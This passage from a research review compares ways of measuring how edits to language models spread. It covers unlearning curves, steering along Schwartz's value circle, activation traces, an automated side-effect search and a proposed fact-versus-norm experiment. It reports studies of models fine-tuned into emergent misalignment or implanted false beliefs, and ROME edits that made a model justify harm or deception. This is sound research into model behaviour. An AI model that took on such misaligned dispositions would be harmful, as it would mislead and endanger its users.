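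To build the test, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 name the topic of each question in an existing hazardous biology question set, which gave 584 topics. A search system then listed the 1,000 Wikipedia articles most similar to each topic, and Claude wrote five multiple-choice questions from each article. For influenza B virus, the ten most similar articles include influenza A, those ranked between 50 and 100 include rhinoviruses, and those ranked beyond 500 include lists of films.

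All eight unlearning methods tested on Llama 3 8B did the most damage near the target, and for most of them accuracy recovered with distance. Recovery was smooth with ELM, while TAR and GradDiff caused large losses at every distance. ELM's curve of accuracy against distance was nearly identical in four model families, so the shape seems to depend more on the method than on the model. Earlier evaluations of these methods had used one general knowledge test and reported little harm.

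The models did much worse on the original hazardous questions than on new questions about the closest topics. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that unlearning suppresses particular phrasings more than the concepts behind them. But the two sets of questions came from different writers and sources, which could explain part of the gap.

Their distance measure is also coarse. When people had to pick which of two articles was closer to a topic, they agreed with the ranking 85% to 97% of the time if one article was very close and the other distant, but no more often than chance if both were distant. The same rank can mean different degrees of relevance in different subjects. The 400th article for influenza may still be relevant, while the 50th for the Hadza people of Tanzania may be off the subject.

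Topic distance would probably work less well for norms. Doping in sport is wrong for reasons similar to those that make exam cheating wrong, but exam timetables are closer to exam cheating in topic. The curve also doesn't separate wanted changes from unwanted ones, and Rinberg and colleagues deliberately leave open what a good curve looks like.

### Schwartz's circle

A measure of distance between values should also predict the direction of change, because raising one value may lower another. Schwartz's circle, which supplied the ten values in the neuron-editing experiments, predicts direction using two axes. One runs from self-enhancement (power and achievement) to self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism, or concern for everyone's welfare). The other runs from conservation (tradition, conformity and security) to openness to change (self-direction and stimulation). Values a quarter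 of the way round the circle from each other serve unrelated motives, so changing one should not affect the other.

Surveys in more than 70 countries support the arrangement, but they show only which values people tend to hold together. Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues (2009), in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, tested whether changing some values also changes the others. In their first experiment, they analysed results from 166 students, who began by ranking 16 values. The researchers then showed most of them a made-up ranking, presented as the average for fellow students, with the values from one end of one axis at the top. They asked these students to explain why students might rank those values so highly, while a control group did a memory task. Everyone then ranked 16 other values. The table shows how many places each kind of value rose or fell on average.

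| Values promoted | Self-transcendence | Self-enhancement | Openness | Conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | +2.34 | −2.60 | −0.13 | +0.38 |
| Self-enhancement | −2.49 | +2.33 | +0.12 | −0.31 |
| Openness | −0.30 | −0.49 | +2.40 | −1.76 |
| Conservation | +0.21 | −0.59 | −2.17 | +2.74 |
| None (control) | −0.06 | −0.25 | +0.18 | +0.05 |

The promoted kind of value rose, the opposite kind fell by a similar amount, and the other two kinds did not differ significantly from the control group. The students could not have copied this pattern directly, because the second list contained new values and the invented ranking had placed the opposite values about level with the unrelated ones.

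In a ranking, some values can rise only if others fall. This explains why some values fell, but not why nearly all of the decline was in the opposite values. A test of models should still score each value separately, so that one can rise without lowering another.

In four further experiments, people unscrambled sentences that reminded them of certain values, and their behavior was then observed. Reminders of achievement, for example, made people solve more of a puzzle and help the experimenter less. This evidence is weaker because other researchers have since failed to reproduce several prominent results from experiments of this type.

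#### The circle in language models

Early attempts to move models along Schwartz's circle of values did not work well. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) added the names of Schwartz's values to questions and found that the names of unrelated values influenced the answers more than the name of the relevant one. The survey training by Nie and colleagues can't test the circle, because it taught models to keep the other values unchanged.

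Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, provide the most direct test. They used a version of the circle with 20 values, 18 degrees apart, and made a steering vector for each value from pairs of answers, one expressing the value and one neutral. They subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each and compared the remaining similarities with the theory's prediction. For two values $k$ steps apart, the prediction is

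$$T = \cos(18^\circ \times k),$$

which is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured similarities in Qwen3.5-9B.

| How they obtained the vectors | Base model | Model trained as an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered activations | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Average difference in activations | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Difference in sparse-autoencoder features | 0.51 | 0.33 |
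| Training a vector to make the chosen answers likelier | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Training a vector on preferences | 0.12 | −0.01 |

The trained vectors raised their target values about as well as the others did, but their correlations with the circle were not statistically significant. The circle therefore describes some ways of changing a model's values better than others. It also fits the assistant less well than it fits the base model, although developers usually want to edit assistants.

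Some of the fit may come from example answers that express several values at once, which would make the vectors of neighbouring values similar. When Abootorabi and colleagues favoured examples that expressed only one value, the correlations fell, but the difference between the two families of methods remained.

They then steered towards each value and measured the model's choices on questions about the other 19. From each result they subtracted the steering vector's average effect and the measured value's average change across vectors. The second subtraction removes changes that steering towards almost anything would cause. Vectors from activation differences produced changes that followed the circle, but the changes from trained vectors showed almost no such pattern.

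These results are relative to the average change across values. Suppose a vector raises a neighbouring value by 8 points, an opposite one by 2, and values by 5 on average. After subtracting that average, the opposite value scores −3 even though it rose. A developer who wants to know whether more ambition makes a model less kind also needs the raw change.

Schwartz's values may also be the wrong ones to map. Arora and colleagues argue that his survey suits chat models poorly, because statements about wanting to enjoy life's pleasures presume an agent with consistent preferences about the world. They prefer traits that show in a reply, such as honesty or curiosity. These traits are easier to score, but they come without a theory of which ones should rise or fall together. A map could use Schwartz's circle of values to predict the direction of changes, then test those predictions by measuring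 the model's conduct.

### Traces in the model's activations

Gradient similarity and related measures need a list of neighbours to compare. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes a method that needs no list. Like the leakage check by Slocum and colleagues, it averages the differences between the original and fine-tuned models' activations on unrelated web text. It takes a separate average for each of the first five tokens. The researchers decode these averages into words and also use them for steering.

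They applied this to 33 fine-tuned models, including 20 with implanted false facts and six with emergent misalignment. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the decoded words included "stocks" and "investments", although the web texts were unrelated to finance. Given these results and up to five questions to ask the models, GPT-5 identified at least the broad subject of the training for 91% of the models. Without the results, it did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

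The traces may be better evidence of what the training was about than of how far a norm has spread. From the traces and sample answers alone, GPT-5 recognised bad training data or odd behaviour in only three of the six misaligned models. The researchers think the traces come from overfitting to a single subject. When they replaced the activations along the trace with the original model's, the trained model got worse at predicting its training documents and, in two of the three models tested, better at predicting ordinary web text.

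Adding one web text for every ten training documents greatly weakened the traces. A norm could therefore seem to reach further than a fact only because the norm's training data contained less unrelated text.

### Searching for unexpected side effects

Any list leaves out effects that nobody thought of. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, look for these by comparing what two models write:

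1. They sort prompts into groups by subject and have the original and edited models answer each one.
2. GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each model in a group and writes a hypothesis about how the models differ.
3. A second model reads the hypothesis and new answers without knowing who wrote them, and scores from 0 to 100 how well each answer fits one model rather than the other.
4. The researchers keep the hypothesis if these scores separate the models better than chance, with a correction for testing many hypotheses.

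The AUC measures separation as the probability that a random answer from one model scores higher than a random answer from the other, with 0.5 being chance. To check the method, the researchers secretly told a model to play one of 36 personas, such as a narcissist or a Buddhist. The search recovered the persona in every run, even from prompts about other subjects, but it worked better for some personas than others. Wanting to influence the world showed up in 88% of the other prompt groups, support for gun rights in 46%, and opposition to LGBTQ rights in 10%. A broad search can therefore miss a norm that a model seldom expresses.

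They then used ROME to make ten factual edits to Llama 3 8B. Only one edit concerned Albania, and it placed the death of a man named Abel Seyler in Tirana. Others concerned a Soviet missile, a death in Tajikistan, and various people's parents and universities. Yet the edited model often brought politics connected with Albania, Belarus or the USSR into unrelated answers. When given the start of a sentence about an entertainer, it routinely described the person as a political figure.

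The edited model also endorsed dominance more often and was more willing to justify harm or deception. A standard test of 135 personas detected almost none of this. The test compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" when a model is asked whether it would say something, and these changed by only about 0.015 on average. The edits affected unrelated behavior, but they barely changed accuracy on questions that followed from the new facts, which rose from 0.57 to 0.59.

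The evidence that factual edits changed the model's ethics is weaker than the evidence for the Albanian politics. A hypothesis usually combines several differences, but the test checks only whether the whole statement separates the models. A hypothesis that mentions both Albania and deception could therefore pass because of Albania alone. The final summary of themes, which includes the ethical shift, was not itself tested statistically. On the persona prompts, 41 of 135 hypotheses passed on average, with an AUC of only 0.63, and the choice of judge affects how many pass. Pope and colleagues also didn't include a control model with ten different edits, so the ethical shift could be damage that any ROME edits would cause.

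The differences the search finds depend on its prompts, and sometimes it finds none. When the researchers compared a model with a version that had unlearned Harry Potter, no hypothesis passed on the persona prompts, but about 10 of 50 passed when the models completed sentences about people and other subjects. The search can therefore add to a planned list but not replace it.

### A proposed experiment: one fact and one norm

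The design below is a proposal, not a completed experiment. It would teach one model a fact and a separate copy a norm, using claims that differ in only a few words:

- **Fact:** "An automatic service charge that diners can remove collects less money than asking diners first."
- **Norm:** "An automatic service charge that diners can remove is fairer than asking diners first."

Each claim would come with a reason, because the reason determines what else should change. The reason for the fact would be that people resent a payment they did not choose and cancel it. The reason for the norm would be that people have to answer a question on the spot but can take their time deciding whether to remove a charge. Both reasons apply to other removable payments, but not to payments that people cannot refuse.

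| Distance in topic | Should change | Should stay |
|---|---|---|
| Near | A taxi app adds a tip that riders can remove | The app adds a tip that riders cannot remove |
| Middle | A shop adds a charity donation that customers can remove | The shop adds one that they cannot remove |
| Far | An employer enrols staff in monthly giving that they can cancel | The employer enrols them in giving that they cannot cancel |

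For every case, researchers would ask both models whether the arrangement collects less money than asking first and whether it is fairer, so that the fact and the norm have the same neighbours at the same topic distances. A full test would need dozens of cases in each cell. Before training, people who had read the claims and reasons would judge which answers should change, and the researchers would keep only the cases on which these judges largely agreed.

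**Plausibility.** The original model should give similar probabilities to the two claims, and similar probabilities to the corresponding answers on the neighbouring cases. If it gives one claim a much higher probability, the researchers should choose another pair.

Both models would train on 10,000 documents generated from the same outlines, with only the claim and its reason swapped, plus 10,000 ordinary web pages. The generated documents would not mention taxis, shops or employers, because the test could otherwise measure recall.

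As a control, a third model would train on the same number of documents that describe service charges without discussing revenue or fairness. Each of the three conditions would need at least five training runs to show how much results vary by chance.

Let $p_j$ be the probability of the taught answer in case $j$, and let $\ell(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The relative reach of an edit is

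$$R_j = \frac{\ell(p_j^{\text{edited}}) - \ell(p_j^{\text{control}})}{\ell(p_0^{\text{edited}}) - \ell(p_0^{\text{control}})},$$

where case 0 is the taught claim itself. Suppose the control gives the taught answer a 10% probability in both cases. If the edited model gives it 90% for the claim and 40% for the taxi app, then $R_j = 1.79 / 4.39 \approx 0.41$. Dividing by the change in the claim allows for one being easier to learn, but the researchers should also compare training checkpoints at which both models accept their claims equally often.

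The researchers would have to decide beforehand how small a difference between the fact and norm curves counts as similar, perhaps 0.1 in $R_j$. The result would support similarity if the curves stayed within that margin of each other at every distance, both for cases that should change and for cases that should stay the same. The uncertainty from the repeated runs would also have to fit inside the margin, because two noisy curves can overlap by chance.

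A clear gap between the norm and the fact would be evidence that they spread differently, and the two columns would help explain why. Suppose that in the far cases where the answers should change, the norm reaches 0.6 and the fact 0.2. If the norm also reaches 0.6 where the answers should stay the same, the model taught the norm has probably learned to favor automatic charges in general. If the norm reaches only 0.1 there, that model has applied the reason more widely than the model taught the fact. The questions about the untaught claim provide another check, because a model taught only that removable charges are fairer should not also conclude that they collect less money.

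Answers to questions may also miss changes in how a model acts. Researchers could ask both edited models to design a payment page for the taxi app, once to raise the most money and once to treat riders fairly, and check whether each design follows from what the model learned. They could also use the automatic search to compare each edited model with the control. If learning the norm made a model more favourable to businesses in general and learning the fact did not, that would be evidence that the two changes spread differently, even if the curves matched.

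One pair of claims can't settle the question for all facts and norms, so the experiment would need to be repeated with pairs on other subjects. It should also be repeated with training on conversations, because a gap that appeared with only one kind of training would not be a general difference between facts and norms.
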